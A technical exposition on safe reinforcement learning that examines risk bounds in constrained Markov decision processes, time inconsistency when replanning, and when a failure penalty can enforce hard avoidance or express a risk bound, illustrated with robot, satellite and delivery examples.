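Under a risk bound, unlike under hard avoidance, the best action in a state can depend on where the run began. Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a road to reach its depot, with an unavoidable 4 per cent chance of failure. If the 5 per cent bound covers the whole trip, the route from the depot can have a risk of at most 0.01/0.96, or about 0.0104, so the robot should take the fast route on only about one in 200 trips from the depot. A robot that starts at the depot faces the same choice in the same state, but should take the fast route four times out of nine.

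In *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study this problem for starts drawn from a probability distribution. The policy can depend on the start, but the designer then has to solve a separate problem for each possible start, which soon becomes impractical. They therefore derive upper limits on the best return from a new starting distribution, so that a designer can judge whether an old policy is still good enough.

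A random start also makes the bound ambiguous. In *Safety of Stochastic Systems*, Wisniewski and Bujorianu distinguish between a bound that holds for every starting state and a weaker one that holds on average over starting states. If half of all runs begin in a state with zero risk and the other half in a state with 2 per cent risk, a 1 per cent bound holds on average but not for runs that begin in the second state.

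### Imposing the bound again midway

The dependence on the start causes problems when a controller replans partway through a run. Bellman's principle says that the remainder of an optimal plan is optimal from the state the system has reached. In *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), Haviv showed that the principle can fail under constraints on expected totals, even when the optimal policy is unique.

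Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through Haviv's example. The constraint limits the long-run share of time in bad states to 0.125. This differs from a probability of failure but leads to the same difficulty. The system starts with an even chance of entering a region where it spends 0.2 of its time in bad states, whatever the controller does. Otherwise it reaches state y, where the controller chooses between a cautious action that earns 10 per step and a bold one that earns 20 but leads to bad states 0.1 of the time.

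A controller that plans from the start has to be cautious at y, because the bold action would bring the average failure probability to 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15, above the limit of 0.125. But a controller that starts at y, or reaches y and applies the limit afresh, should be bold, because the failure probability from there is only 0.1. This conflict between the original plan and the new one is called time inconsistency.

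Replanning can reduce the expected reward. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe a rover that can explore a cave through tunnel A or tunnel B. Tunnel A is more rewarding but has an even chance of being rocky, in which case it causes 10 units of wheel damage. The expected damage must be at most 5. A noisy sensor reading at the entrance to A changes the expected damage there to 8 or 2, with equal probability. The best initial plan is to go through A whatever the reading, which earns 12 and meets the limit because the expected damage averages 5 across the two readings. Going straight to B earns 10. But a rover that sets out for A and reapplies the limit after a bad reading will turn to B, and on average it earns less than if it had chosen B at the outset.

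The delivery robot is vulnerable in the same way. Once it has drawn the fast route, its risk is 10 per cent, twice the bound. If it redrew whenever the chosen route broke the bound, it would end up on the careful route and earn 2, less than it would have earned on the middle route.

Researchers disagree about whether the original plan is at fault. Chong and colleagues argue that it still satisfies a form of Bellman's principle. They say the chance of landing in the bad region uses up 0.075 of Haviv's limit, leaving a limit of 0.05 at y, so caution there is correct. They concede that the adjustment can also loosen the limit. In their lottery example, a person limits the chance of going broke before retirement. If winning the lottery is unlikely enough, the optimal plan is to squander the winnings, because ruin after such a rare event barely changes the overall chance of going broke.

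Haviv proposed applying the limit to every run separately, except for a set of runs with total probability zero. This removes the inconsistency but can make the problem impossible to solve. In Haviv's example, half of all runs exceed the limit whatever the controller does. The proposal also doesn't help with failure risk, because the failure counter is 0 or 1 on any single run, so requiring it to be at most 0.05 on every run is the same as hard avoidance.

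A controller can avoid the conflict by keeping track of its remaining risk budget. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) adds this budget to the state. At each step the controller picks an action and assigns a budget to every possible next state. For failure risk, the probability-weighted average of these budgets, with failure counted as 1, must not exceed the current budget. The robot crossing the road starts with a budget of 0.05 and has a 0.04 chance of failing on the road. Its budget at the depot is therefore the remaining 0.01 divided by the 0.96 chance of getting there, or about 0.0104. A new plan made at the depot with that budget agrees with the old one. The Bellman equation holds again, but adding a continuous variable to the state makes the computation much larger.

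A designer can also avoid tracking the budget by searching for the right penalty. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) notes that the best action then depends only on the current state, but that the penalty depends on the initial state and the bound. If the designer solves the problem again from a later state with the same bound, the penalty will generally differ.

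### When the size of a failure matters

A bound on the probability of failure does not distinguish between a storm tank that overflows by a centimetre and one that floods a street. Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021), in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, also measure severity, using the conditional value-at-risk at level α, which is the average loss over the worst fraction α of runs. A chance constraint limits only the value-at-risk, the loss at the boundary of that fraction, which does not depend on how large the losses beyond it are.

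Suppose one controller lets a tank overflow by 10 centimetres in 5 per cent of storms, and another lets it overflow by 100 centimetres in 4 per cent. Both meet a bound of η = 0.05, and the second has the lower failure probability. The value-at-risk at the 5 per cent level is zero for both. The conditional value-at-risk is 10 centimetres for the first controller and (4 × 100 + 1 × 0)/5 = 80 centimetres for the second.

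Chapman and colleagues apply the measure to the largest departure from the desired operating region over a whole run, because in stormwater management the highest water level often matters more than the accumulated excess. They solve the problem exactly by including the largest departure so far in the state, but the method is practical only for small systems.

If failure is all or nothing, conditional value-at-risk adds no information beyond the failure probability ρ. Score each run 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise. The average score over the worst fraction α of runs is ρ/α, or 1 if ρ is larger than α, so limiting it amounts to limiting ρ. Conditional value-at-risk also does not remove time inconsistency. Chow and Pavone give an example in which it is acceptable in every state the system could reach after one step, but unacceptable when measured from the start.

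## Why a large enough penalty can enforce hard avoidance

In the four-route example, a fixed penalty p can enforce hard avoidance. The sheltered route carries no risk, so it scores 1 whatever the penalty. The careful route scores 2 − 0.01p, the middle route 5 − 0.05p and the fast route 10 − 0.10p. These scores fall below 1 when p exceeds 100, 80 and 90 respectively. The robot therefore takes the sheltered route for every p above 100, as hard avoidance requires.

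Each of these thresholds is the extra return a route offers, divided by its risk. The same calculation works for any policy. Let G₀ be the highest expected return among policies with zero risk. A risky policy π scores less than the best safe one exactly when

p > (G(π) − G₀) / ρ(π)

A finite penalty can therefore enforce hard avoidance as long as the extra return per unit of risk is bounded across policies. With four routes, it is. But a system that runs for many steps has a huge number of policies, and some of them fail so late that their discounted risk is tiny, so the ratio might not be bounded. For systems without noise, the central theorem of Massiani and colleagues gives conditions under which it is bounded and a formula for a large enough penalty.

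### Safe value functions

V_p(x) is the highest penalised return, G − pρ, that any policy can achieve from state x. For states in the viability kernel, V(x) is the highest return among policies that never fail. V_p is a safe value function if, from every state x in the kernel, every policy that is optimal under the penalty avoids failure and earns V(x).

If V_p is a safe value function, then V_p(x) = V(x) for every x in the kernel. The optimal policies from x have zero risk, so the term pρ is zero for them whatever the size of p.

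Larger penalties work too. Suppose that at p = 100 every optimal policy from the kernel is safe, and the designer raises p to 1,000. The safe policies score exactly what they did before, and the unsafe ones score less. The same policies come out on top, with the same values. So a designer who overshoots loses nothing, at least on paper. The extra penalty only lowers the values of states outside the kernel, from which failure is unavoidable. (In such a doomed state, a controller with a very large penalty will put off the failure for as long as it can, because discounting makes a late failure cheaper.)

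### Comparing doomed states with viable ones

To check whether V_p is safe, one could compare every unsafe policy with every safe one. Massiani and colleagues found a much simpler test that looks only at the values of states. In continuous time, V_p is a safe value function if

highest V_p outside the kernel < lowest V inside the kernel

The zeroth-order condition requires the best doomed state to have a lower value than the worst viable one. It is called zeroth-order because it compares values and not their rates of change.

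The proof compares any policy that starts in the kernel and leaves it at some time T with a second policy that copies the first until T and then switches to a safe policy. Both collect the same rewards up to T. From then on, the first can earn at most the value of the best doomed state, while the second earns at least the value of the worst viable one. The second policy is therefore better, so the first is not optimal.

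The same argument also covers very late failures. If a policy leaves the kernel at a late time T, discounting shrinks its risk and the extra return from leaving by the same factor, so the ratio of extra return to risk does not grow with T. This relies on the return and the penalty having the same discount factor.

In discrete time, the step that takes the system out of the kernel earns a reward of its own, and a large reward could make leaving worthwhile even if the next state is poor. The condition becomes

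r_out + γ · (highest V_p outside) < r_in + γ · (lowest V inside)

where r_out is the highest reward for any action whose next state is outside the kernel, and r_in is the lowest reward for any action that stays inside.

### How large the penalty has to be

In a doomed state, the failure penalty is discounted over the time left until failure. If failure is an hour away and the controller gives almost no weight to anything beyond the next minute, even an enormous penalty has little effect. Massiani and colleagues therefore assume that the system fails within some time T_f from any doomed state, whatever the controller does. A deterministic system with finitely many states always has such a bound, because a doomed run can never visit the same state twice. If it did, the controller could repeat that loop forever without failing.

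In continuous time, a reward at time t has weight e^(−t/τ), where the constant τ sets how far ahead the controller looks. Let R be the highest reward per unit of time outside the kernel. A run that starts in a doomed state and fails at time t earns at most Rτ(1 − e^(−t/τ)) before it fails, and then loses p·e^(−t/τ). When p is large, the least bad case is the latest possible failure, at t = T_f. So for every doomed state x,

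V_p(x) ≤ Rτ(1 − e^(−T_f/τ)) − p·e^(−T_f/τ)

The right-hand side falls without limit as p grows, and it is the same for all doomed states. The lowest value inside the kernel, V_min, does not depend on p. The penalty can therefore always push every doomed state below every viable one. Setting the bound below V_min and solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = (Rτ − V_min) · e^(T_f/τ) − Rτ

For every p above p*, V_p is a safe value function. The discrete version follows in the same way:

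p* = [ R(1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_min ] / γ^(T_f)

The toy car approaching a wall shows how the discrete formula works. Suppose that each step earns the new speed, including a step that ends in a crash, and that γ = 0.9. The highest reward is 3 and the lowest is 0. The worst viable state is a car that has stopped against the wall, with value 0. The longest-lived doomed state is speed 3 with two cells left, where the driver can brake once and then crashes on the second step, so T_f = 2. The formula gives

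p* = (3 × 2.71 + 3/0.9 − 0) / 0.81 ≈ 14.2

A penalty of about 3.6 is enough. The state that requires the largest penalty is speed 3 with five cells left. A driver who brakes properly from there earns 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 1 = 4.61. One who holds the speed, brakes once and then accelerates into the wall earns 3 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 3 = 7.23, minus the penalty p weighted by 0.729. Crashing is therefore worse than braking if p exceeds (7.23 − 4.61)/0.729 ≈ 3.6.

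The formula gives a penalty about four times as large because it compares the best conceivable doomed run with the worst viable state, even though no single decision is a choice between those two. The resulting penalty is sufficient but usually larger than necessary.

Massiani and colleagues add that the theorem still holds if the system can recover from failure, but the penalty threshold is higher because it must offset the rewards the system could collect after failing.

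### A robot on a shelf

Massiani and colleagues solve one example exactly. A robot on a shelf of length L can drive in either direction at speed v or stand still. If it crosses the edge at x = 0, it falls for a time T_f and then breaks on the floor. The reward is deliberately bad, since the robot loses 1 per unit of time on the shelf, except at the far end, where it earns 0, and gains 1 per unit of time while falling.

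At the edge, the robot has two sensible options. With L = 1 and v = 0.2, driving to the far end takes 5 units of time. With τ = 1, it costs 1 − e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.993 in total. Falling earns 1 − e^(−T_f) and then costs p·e^(−T_f). If the fall takes 1 unit of time, the robot prefers to stay on the shelf when

0.632 − 0.368p < −0.993

which means p > 4.4. The general formula gives the same number, so here it is exact.

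If the fall takes 3 units of time, the threshold rises to about 39, mostly because the penalty arrives later and is discounted more. The robot also has more time to collect rewards during the longer fall, but this accounts for little of the increase. The table gives the threshold for other values of τ.

| Time constant τ | p* for a fall time of 1 | p* for a fall time of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 27 | 81,377 |
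| 1 | 4.4 | 39 |
| 10 | 5.4 | 8.8 |
| No discounting | 6 | 8 |

If the robot's horizon τ is short and the fall is long, the exponential factor e^(T_f/τ) makes the required penalty extremely large. However, looking further ahead does not always lower the threshold. With a fall time of 1, the threshold rises again from 4.4 to 6 as τ grows, because the robot then counts the full loss from driving to the far end. In the last row, the drive loses 5 and the fall earns 1 or 3, so the penalty must exceed 6 or 8, respectively.

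Because of the exponential factor, Massiani and colleagues recommend penalising the earlier state when one doomed state leads to another. The shelf robot would get the penalty when it goes over the edge rather than when it hits the floor. If the run also ends at the edge, the threshold for τ = 1 would be about 1 whether the fall takes 1 unit of time or 3.

### A satellite and the choice of reward

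The second example is a simulated satellite that moves towards or away from a planet. Gravity pulls it in, its orbital motion pushes it out, and a small thruster can push it either way. It fails if its distance from the planet drops to 1 (a crash) or reaches 15 (out of radio range). Without thrust, the forces balance at a distance of 10, and the task is to get there and stay. Massiani and colleagues put the distance and velocity on a grid of 401 by 301 points, let the controller act once a second, set γ = 0.6 and computed the value functions by dynamic programming. They tried several rewards for this task.

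| Reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at the balance point, 0 elsewhere | any above 0 |
| 1 whenever the distance is between 9 and 11, 0 elsewhere | 111 |
| −1 at speeds of 2 or more, plus a cost for using the thruster | 136 |

The first reward barely needs a penalty, because a satellite that is bound to fail can never collect it. But it is hard to learn from, because the reward is zero in almost every state. Engineers therefore often replace such a reward with a denser one that gives more guidance, a practice called reward shaping. The other two rewards are shaped in this way, and both need a penalty about a hundred times the size of the reward.

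The second reward ignores velocity, so a satellite moving through the right region too fast to avoid a crash still receives 1 for each second it spends there. The third penalizes speed and fuel use, which makes some viable states unattractive because the satellite must brake hard to survive from them. Heavy discounting also shrinks the penalty for later failures. With γ = 0.6, a failure nine seconds away has a weight of only about 0.01, so a penalty of 111 counts for about 1.1.

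Massiani and colleagues derive guidelines for reward design from this. Adding reward inside the kernel or cost outside it never raises the penalty needed and may lower it, while doing the reverse can raise it. Designers who don't know the exact kernel often still know some states that are clearly safe and some from which failure is clearly unavoidable, and can place their rewards accordingly.

The method can also find the kernel. If the reward is zero everywhere, any positive penalty gives a safe value function. Viable states then have value 0 and doomed states have negative values, so the kernel is the set of states with value 0. However, the gap between the two groups can be very small. In the satellite simulation with p = 1, it was about 0.005, and a numerical error of that size would misclassify some states.

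### Choosing a penalty without knowing the threshold

The formula for p* is rarely usable directly, because the designer would need to know V_min and T_f. Some methods instead learn the penalty during training, but this does not guarantee an optimal policy free of violations, according to *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026).

A cruder formula needs less information. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, charge a cost C at every step after a failure, forever, which is the same as a single penalty of C/(1 − γ). They assume that rewards lie between r_min and r_max and that every doomed state leads to failure within H steps. An unsafe action can then earn at most r_max until the failure and −C from then on, while a safe one earns at least r_min forever. Comparing the two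 gives their condition:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

The proof allows H steps between the unsafe action and the failure, which is one too few. The action takes one step to reach a doomed state, and the system may survive another H steps from there, so the exponent should be H + 1. This makes little difference at γ = 0.99, the value in their experiments.

Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on simulated walking and running robots that had to avoid falling over or hitting their heads on the ground. Their algorithm learns a model of the robot, uses it to predict ten steps ahead, and sets C from the rewards observed so far. It matched or beat the returns of several other safe-learning algorithms with far fewer failures. When they fixed C by hand, larger values led to fewer failures but slower progress on the task.

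A very large penalty has a drawback in practice, even though it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The theorem describes the exact solution, which a learning algorithm has to find from limited experience. Massiani and colleagues also point out that the separation between the inside and the outside of the kernel no longer holds when a neural network represents the value function. The network shares its parameters across all states, so a huge negative value on one side of the boundary can distort its estimates on the other. They leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough in that case.

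### Failures that can take arbitrarily long

The assumption that doomed states fail within a fixed time T_f excludes many standard models. Engineers usually assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, which means that the velocities of two nearby states differ by at most a constant times the distance between them. Two runs that start close together then stay close for a while, so in continuous time a state just outside the kernel behaves for a long time like a neighbour just inside it, which never fails. The closer the state is to the edge, the longer it takes to fail, so no single T_f covers all doomed states. The shelf robot is an exception because its velocity jumps at the edge.

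A system from the discussion of viability kernels shows that the assumption can matter. The system follows x′ = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 0.5. Its safe set is [−1, 1], and its viability kernel is [−0.5, 0.5]. Each step gives a reward of u + 0.5, and the system starts at x = 0.5. The only safe policy is to choose u = −0.5 forever, which gives zero reward at every step.

Now suppose the controller chooses u = −0.5 + ε on the first step, for some small ε > 0. It gains ε and lands at 0.5 + ε, just outside the kernel. If it chooses u = −0.5 from then on, its distance from 0.5 doubles at every step, and it fails at the first step k where 2ᵏ > 1/ε. With a discount factor of 1/4, the penalty has a weight of (1/4)ᵏ, which is less than ε², so the controller loses less than pε². For any p, however large, the gain exceeds the loss if ε < 1/p. With p = 1,000 and ε = 0.0005, the system fails at step 11, where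 the discounted penalty is 0.00024, less than the gain of 0.0005.

No finite penalty enforces hard avoidance here, even though the system has no noise and a good kernel. This result depends on the heavy discounting. With a discount factor above 1/2, a finite penalty would be enough from the same starting state, because the weight of the penalty would shrink more slowly than the gain from allowing failure.

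Massiani and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that Lipschitz models are often wrong at the edge of the kernel, even if they are accurate elsewhere. One standard model of walking implies that a person who is bound to fall might take infinitely many steps first. In more detailed calculations, any walker who can avoid falling can stop within two steps. Likewise, a model of landing honeybees fits their flight paths well but implies that touching down would take infinitely long, whereas real bees land because they stick out their legs. A designer can add such facts to the model, for example as a sudden switch in the dynamics, or put the states on a grid, as in the satellite simulation. A grid guarantees that T_f exists, but a finer grid includes states closer to the edge and may need a larger penalty.

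Massiani and colleagues leave conditions for Lipschitz models as an open problem. Researchers still use penalties for such systems, but as approximations to the constraint. *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration* (2026) is one example.

### What noise changes

The theorem covers only deterministic systems. Massiani and colleagues expect a version with the invariance kernel to hold for noisy systems, but they do not prove it. A small example shows that this version needs a further condition.

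A controller makes a single choice, a number a between 0 and 1, which might be a speed. It earns a and fails with probability a². The choice a = 0 is perfectly safe, so the starting state is in the invariance kernel, and any failure is immediate, so there is no problem with late failures. Hard avoidance requires a = 0. The penalised objective is

a − p·a²

The objective's slope is 1 − 2pa, which is positive at a = 0 for any penalty p. The objective is highest at a = 1/(2p) if p is at least 1/2, and at a = 1 if p is smaller.

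| Penalty p | Best choice a | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.000025 |

The risk shrinks quickly as p grows but never reaches zero, because the extra return per unit of risk is a/a² = 1/a, which has no upper limit as a approaches zero. The risk curve flattens out near zero, so the first small step away from safety adds almost no risk. If the probability of failure were a instead of a², the ratio would be 1 everywhere, and any penalty above 1 would make the controller choose a = 0. Many real risks plausibly flatten out in the same way. For example, a car that drives slightly faster than a crawl gains time in proportion to its speed, but may hardly become more dangerous.

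In optimisation theory, a penalty is exact if some finite weight on it gives the solution of the constrained problem. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, smooth penalties such as squares typically need an infinite weight, and only certain penalties with a kink can be exact, under further conditions. In the example, the risk a² acts as a squared penalty on a. In *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues restate the earlier theorem to say that the discounted risk is an exact penalty for deterministic systems. They also show that this penalty stops being exact if the objective rewards the controller for acting randomly.

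With finitely many states and actions, a large enough penalty enforces zero risk wherever zero risk is possible, even with noise. There are only finitely many deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone, so there is a largest ratio of extra return to risk among them, and the penalty p only has to exceed it. That ratio can be very large. If a shortcut gains 1 and fails one time in a million, p has to exceed a million. The threshold depends on the rewards, the discounting and the time to failure, as in a deterministic system, but with noise it also depends on how rare the rarest failure is.

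Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, make this dependence explicit. They consider tasks without discounting that end either at a goal or in an unsafe state, and call a policy safe if it has the lowest possible probability of ending in an unsafe one, which need not be zero. A sufficient penalty, in their result, is

(R_max − R_min) · D / Δ

Here R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards per step, D is the longest expected duration of a run under any policy, and Δ measures how much the choice of policy affects the outcome. For any two policies, there is a state from which their probabilities of avoiding failure differ most, and Δ is the smallest such difference across all pairs of policies. The reasoning is the same as for the four routes. An unsafe policy can gain only a limited amount of reward, and its probability of incurring the penalty is at least Δ higher.

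For the delivery robot, the rewards differ by at most 9, a run lasts one step, and the two closest routes differ in risk by 0.01. The formula gives a penalty of 900, although only 100 is needed. In the example with risk a², two choices can have arbitrarily close risks, so Δ is zero and the formula gives no finite penalty.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that estimating D and Δ from experience is infeasible in most tasks. Their learning algorithm instead bases its penalty on the difference between the highest and lowest values it has estimated so far, which amounts to assuming Δ = 1. In a grid world with lava, where a quarter of the robot's moves were random, this gave a reasonable balance between safety and learning speed. Smaller penalties led to policies that ended in the lava more often, and larger ones slowed learning. The same group still recommends this method in *An Unreasonably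 Simple Approach to Safe RL* (2026), partly because the designer has nothing to tune.

The theorem also holds for infinite action sets if the risk of unsafe actions has a positive lower bound, which the example with risk a² lacks. If every action that is not perfectly safe leads to failure within H steps with probability at least q > 0, whatever the controller does next, then the penalty reduces the expected return from the moment of that action by at least qγ^H·p. The possible gain is bounded, so a large enough p rules the action out.

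Thomas and colleagues sketch a similar extension to noise, but they allow actions whose lowest attainable risk is below some level θ, and their formula works only if qγ^H is greater than θ. They also remark that q cannot exceed θ, which would make this condition impossible to meet. The condition can be met only if the risk of every forbidden action is well above θ, and there is no such gap when risk varies continuously from one action to the next.

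For noisy systems, removing unsafe actions has a firmer theoretical basis than penalising them. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues study a filter that replaces only the actions that could lead out of the invariance kernel. They assume that the kernel is not empty, every run starts inside it and such a filter is available. The system then never leaves the kernel, even during training, and a policy that is nearly optimal with the filter in place is nearly optimal among all safe policies. In the example with risk a², the filter would allow only a = 0, which no finite penalty achieves. However, unlike setting a penalty, building the filter requires knowing the kernel.

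## Why a failure penalty does not in general express a risk bound

In a finite system where zero risk is possible, a designer who wants zero risk can safely set the penalty higher than necessary. If the bound is above zero, however, the best policy within it usually fails some of the time. Raising the penalty lowers that policy's score, and a high enough penalty makes the controller switch to a more cautious policy. The penalty would therefore have to be exactly right, and usually no such value exists.

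Here, a penalty p expresses the bound η if every policy that is optimal under the penalty has risk at most η and earns G*(η), the highest expected return within the bound. The definition covers every optimal policy because the designer can't choose which one the software returns.

### A controller with two actions

Massiani and colleagues give a counterexample with one safe state and one failure state. In the safe state, the controller can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to the failure state for a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk must be at most η = 0.01.

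Suppose that the controller chooses only once, at the start, and jumps with probability θ. Its expected return is θ. Failure comes one step after a jump, so the discounted risk is 0.1θ. The bound therefore allows θ up to 0.1, and the best permitted controller jumps with probability 0.1 and earns 0.1. The penalised objective is

θ − p · 0.1θ = θ(1 − 0.1p)

This is a straight line in θ, so its maximum is at one end unless the line is flat.

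| Penalty p | Optimal θ | Expected return | Discounted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Exactly 10 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Above 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No penalty expresses the bound here. With a penalty below 10, the controller always fails, which is ten times the permitted risk. With a penalty above 10, it never fails, but it gives up all the return that the bound would have allowed. At exactly 10, the right policy is optimal, but so are always failing and never risking failure.

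The objective printed in the paper has an extra factor of 0.1, which does not change the best θ. In the system as Massiani and colleagues draw it, a controller that stays faces the same choice at the next step. If it jumps with probability θ each time, its return is θ/(0.9 + 0.1θ) and its discounted risk is a tenth of its return, so the best permitted θ is 1/11 instead of 1/10. The controller is still indifferent at p = 10, so the conclusion still holds.

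The critical penalty also does not depend on the bound. If the designer relaxes η from 0.01 to 0.05, the best θ in the one-choice version rises from 0.1 to 0.5. But 10 is still the only penalty at which either value is optimal, and the set of optimal policies at that penalty does not change.

Massiani and colleagues attribute the problem to randomness in the best policy under a risk bound, which is usually random. Under a penalty, a random policy is optimal only when several actions tie for best, so the right penalty must make a safe action and an unsafe action equally good. The objective then does not limit how often the controller takes the unsafe action.

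### Corners and edges

The delivery robot example shows the same thing with more options. Its four routes score 1, 2 − 0.01p, 5 − 0.05p and 10 − 0.10p.

| Penalty p | Route taken | Risk | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 88.9 | Fast | 0.10 | 10 |
| 88.9 to 100 | Careful | 0.01 | 2 |
| Above 100 | Sheltered | 0 | 1 |

When the penalty p rises past 88.9, the robot switches from the fast route to the careful one. It never takes the middle route, which beats the careful route only if p is below 75 and beats the fast route only if p is above 100. Under a risk bound of 0.05, the robot could earn 5 with a fixed route or 5.56 with a random choice of route. With the penalty instead, it either runs twice the permitted risk or earns at most 2.

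Schmid and colleagues prove that the risk of a penalised-optimal policy never rises as the penalty grows. In this example the risk falls in steps, from 0.10 to 0.01 to 0, and a bound of 0.05 lies between the first two values.

The same happens in any system with finitely many states and actions, provided that return and risk share a discount factor or the mission has a fixed length. The attainable set is then the convex hull of finitely many points, so it is a polygon. Policies with the same penalised score c lie on the line

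G = c + pρ

which has slope p. To find the highest score, slide this line upwards without tilting it until it is about to leave the polygon. At that moment it touches the polygon either at a single corner or along a whole edge.

- If the line touches a corner, every optimal policy has the risk and return of that corner. The penalty expresses a bound equal to the corner's risk.
- If the line touches an edge and p is positive, the right end of the edge has both more risk and more return than the left end. A bound below the risk of the right end rules out the policy there, although it is optimal under the penalty. A looser bound allows the right end, so the policy at the left end earns less than it could. The penalty therefore expresses no bound at all.

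A polygon has finitely many corners, so a penalty can express only finitely many values of η, apart from bounds too loose to restrict the controller. For the delivery robot these values are 0, 0.01 and 0.10. If a designer picks a round number such as 0.05 without knowing the polygon, it will almost always fall on an edge between corners. How much return is lost as a result depends on how far apart the corners are.

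Zero risk is a special case because no policy can have negative risk, so the polygon lies on or to the right of the line ρ = 0. If zero risk is attainable, the best zero-risk policy is at the highest point where the polygon meets this line, and that point is a corner. The edge leading away from the corner has a finite slope, equal to the largest extra return per unit of risk, which is 100 for the delivery robot. Any steeper line touches the polygon only at the corner. If noise makes zero risk unattainable, the best policy with the lowest attainable risk is at a corner for the same reason, so a large enough penalty can still express the goal of failing as rarely as possible.

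With infinitely many actions, the trade-off curve can bend smoothly instead of having corners, and a tuned penalty can then express a positive bound. In the earlier example with return a and risk a², a penalty of 10 expresses a bound of 0.0025.

Designers may also refuse to let the controller choose at random. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, notes that randomisation is hard to defend in applications such as autonomous driving, because people want decisions that they can explain and reproduce. Banning random choices allows a penalty to express some additional bounds. At η = 0.005, for example, the best single route is the sheltered one, which the robot takes at any penalty above 100. But the ban does not help at η = 0.05, where the best single route is the middle one. That route lies below the edge between the careful and fast routes, so no penalty makes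 it the optimal choice.

### Why strong duality does not help

Constrained Markov decision processes have strong duality, which means that the constrained problem and its best penalised version have the same optimal value. But a designer cannot in general solve the constrained problem just by finding the best penalty and then solving the resulting ordinary problem.

The theorem concerns the Lagrangian, which is the penalised objective plus a constant:

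G(π) − p · (ρ(π) − η)

Let d(p) be the highest value of the Lagrangian over all policies at penalty p. The best policy within the bound has ρ ≤ η, so its Lagrangian is at least its return, G*(η). Therefore d(p) ≥ G*(η) for every penalty p. Strong duality means that the lowest value of d(p) equals G*(η). The penalty that attains this value is the optimal Lagrange multiplier, p*.

For the delivery robot with η = 0.05:

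| Penalty p | Optimal policies | d(p) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Fast | 6.00 |
| 88.9 | Fast, careful and every mixture of the two | 5.56 |
| 100 | Careful, sheltered and every mixture of the two | 6.00 |

The lowest value is 5.56, which is the best reward within the bound. The theorem holds and gives the designer the right value and multiplier, but not the right policy. At p = 88.9, the fast route earns 10 and loses 4.44 for exceeding the bound by 0.05. The careful route earns 2 and gains a credit of 3.56 for the 0.04 of risk it leaves unused. Both totals are 5.56, but the credit exists only in the formula, so a robot on the careful route still earns 2.

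*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) states that every solution of the bounded-risk problem is optimal under the penalty p*, but the converse can fail. When p* is positive, a policy that is optimal under the penalty solves the bounded-risk problem only if its risk is exactly η, which the penalised problem does not require. If only one policy is optimal at p*, it must be the solution.

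Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect ties to be widespread. At p*, some deterministic policy is optimal, and so is the solution of the constrained problem. That solution often has to be random, and when it does, several policies must tie. Szepesvári uses the same reasoning against what he calls the "scalarization fallacy", the belief that merging several rewards into one with the optimal multipliers is enough.

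Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob picks each option with equal probability, every strategy wins her zero on average. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and beat her every time. Only the uniform strategy leaves him nothing to exploit. In the delivery problem, the person setting the penalty plays Bob's role. The penalty should rise if the robot always takes the fast route, because its risk is then too high, and fall if the robot always takes the careful route. There is no reason to change the penalty only when the robot takes the fast route with probability 4/9.

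Strong duality therefore protects a learning algorithm less than it seems to. Massiani and colleagues point out that algorithms which adjust the policy and the multiplier together typically rely on the assumption that the policy they find meets the constraint. Schmid and colleagues note that without random policies, even the equality of values can fail. If the delivery robot must commit to a single route, the most it can earn within the bound is 5, but the lowest value of d(p) is still 5.56.

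### Dividing time between regions

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues illustrate the problem with a task that has no failure event. An agent moves between three regions, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂. From either of those it can stay or return to R₀. In the long run it must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and it should spend as much of the rest as possible in R₀.

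The requirements allow the agent to spend at most a third of its time in R₀. An agent that always chooses between its two available moves with equal probability spends exactly a third of its time in each region, so this policy is optimal.

We now replace the requirements with fixed per-step rewards of 1 in R₀, w₁ in R₁ and w₂ in R₂.

- If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to R₀ at every other step. Only half its time is left for R₁ and R₂, which need two thirds between them.
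- If either weight is above 1, the agent settles permanently in a region with the highest weight.
- If one weight is 1 and the other is lower, the agent neglects the region with the lower weight.
- If both weights are 1, every step earns the same, so every policy is optimal.

The only weights that make the right policy optimal also make every other policy optimal. This includes a policy that stays in R₁ forever.

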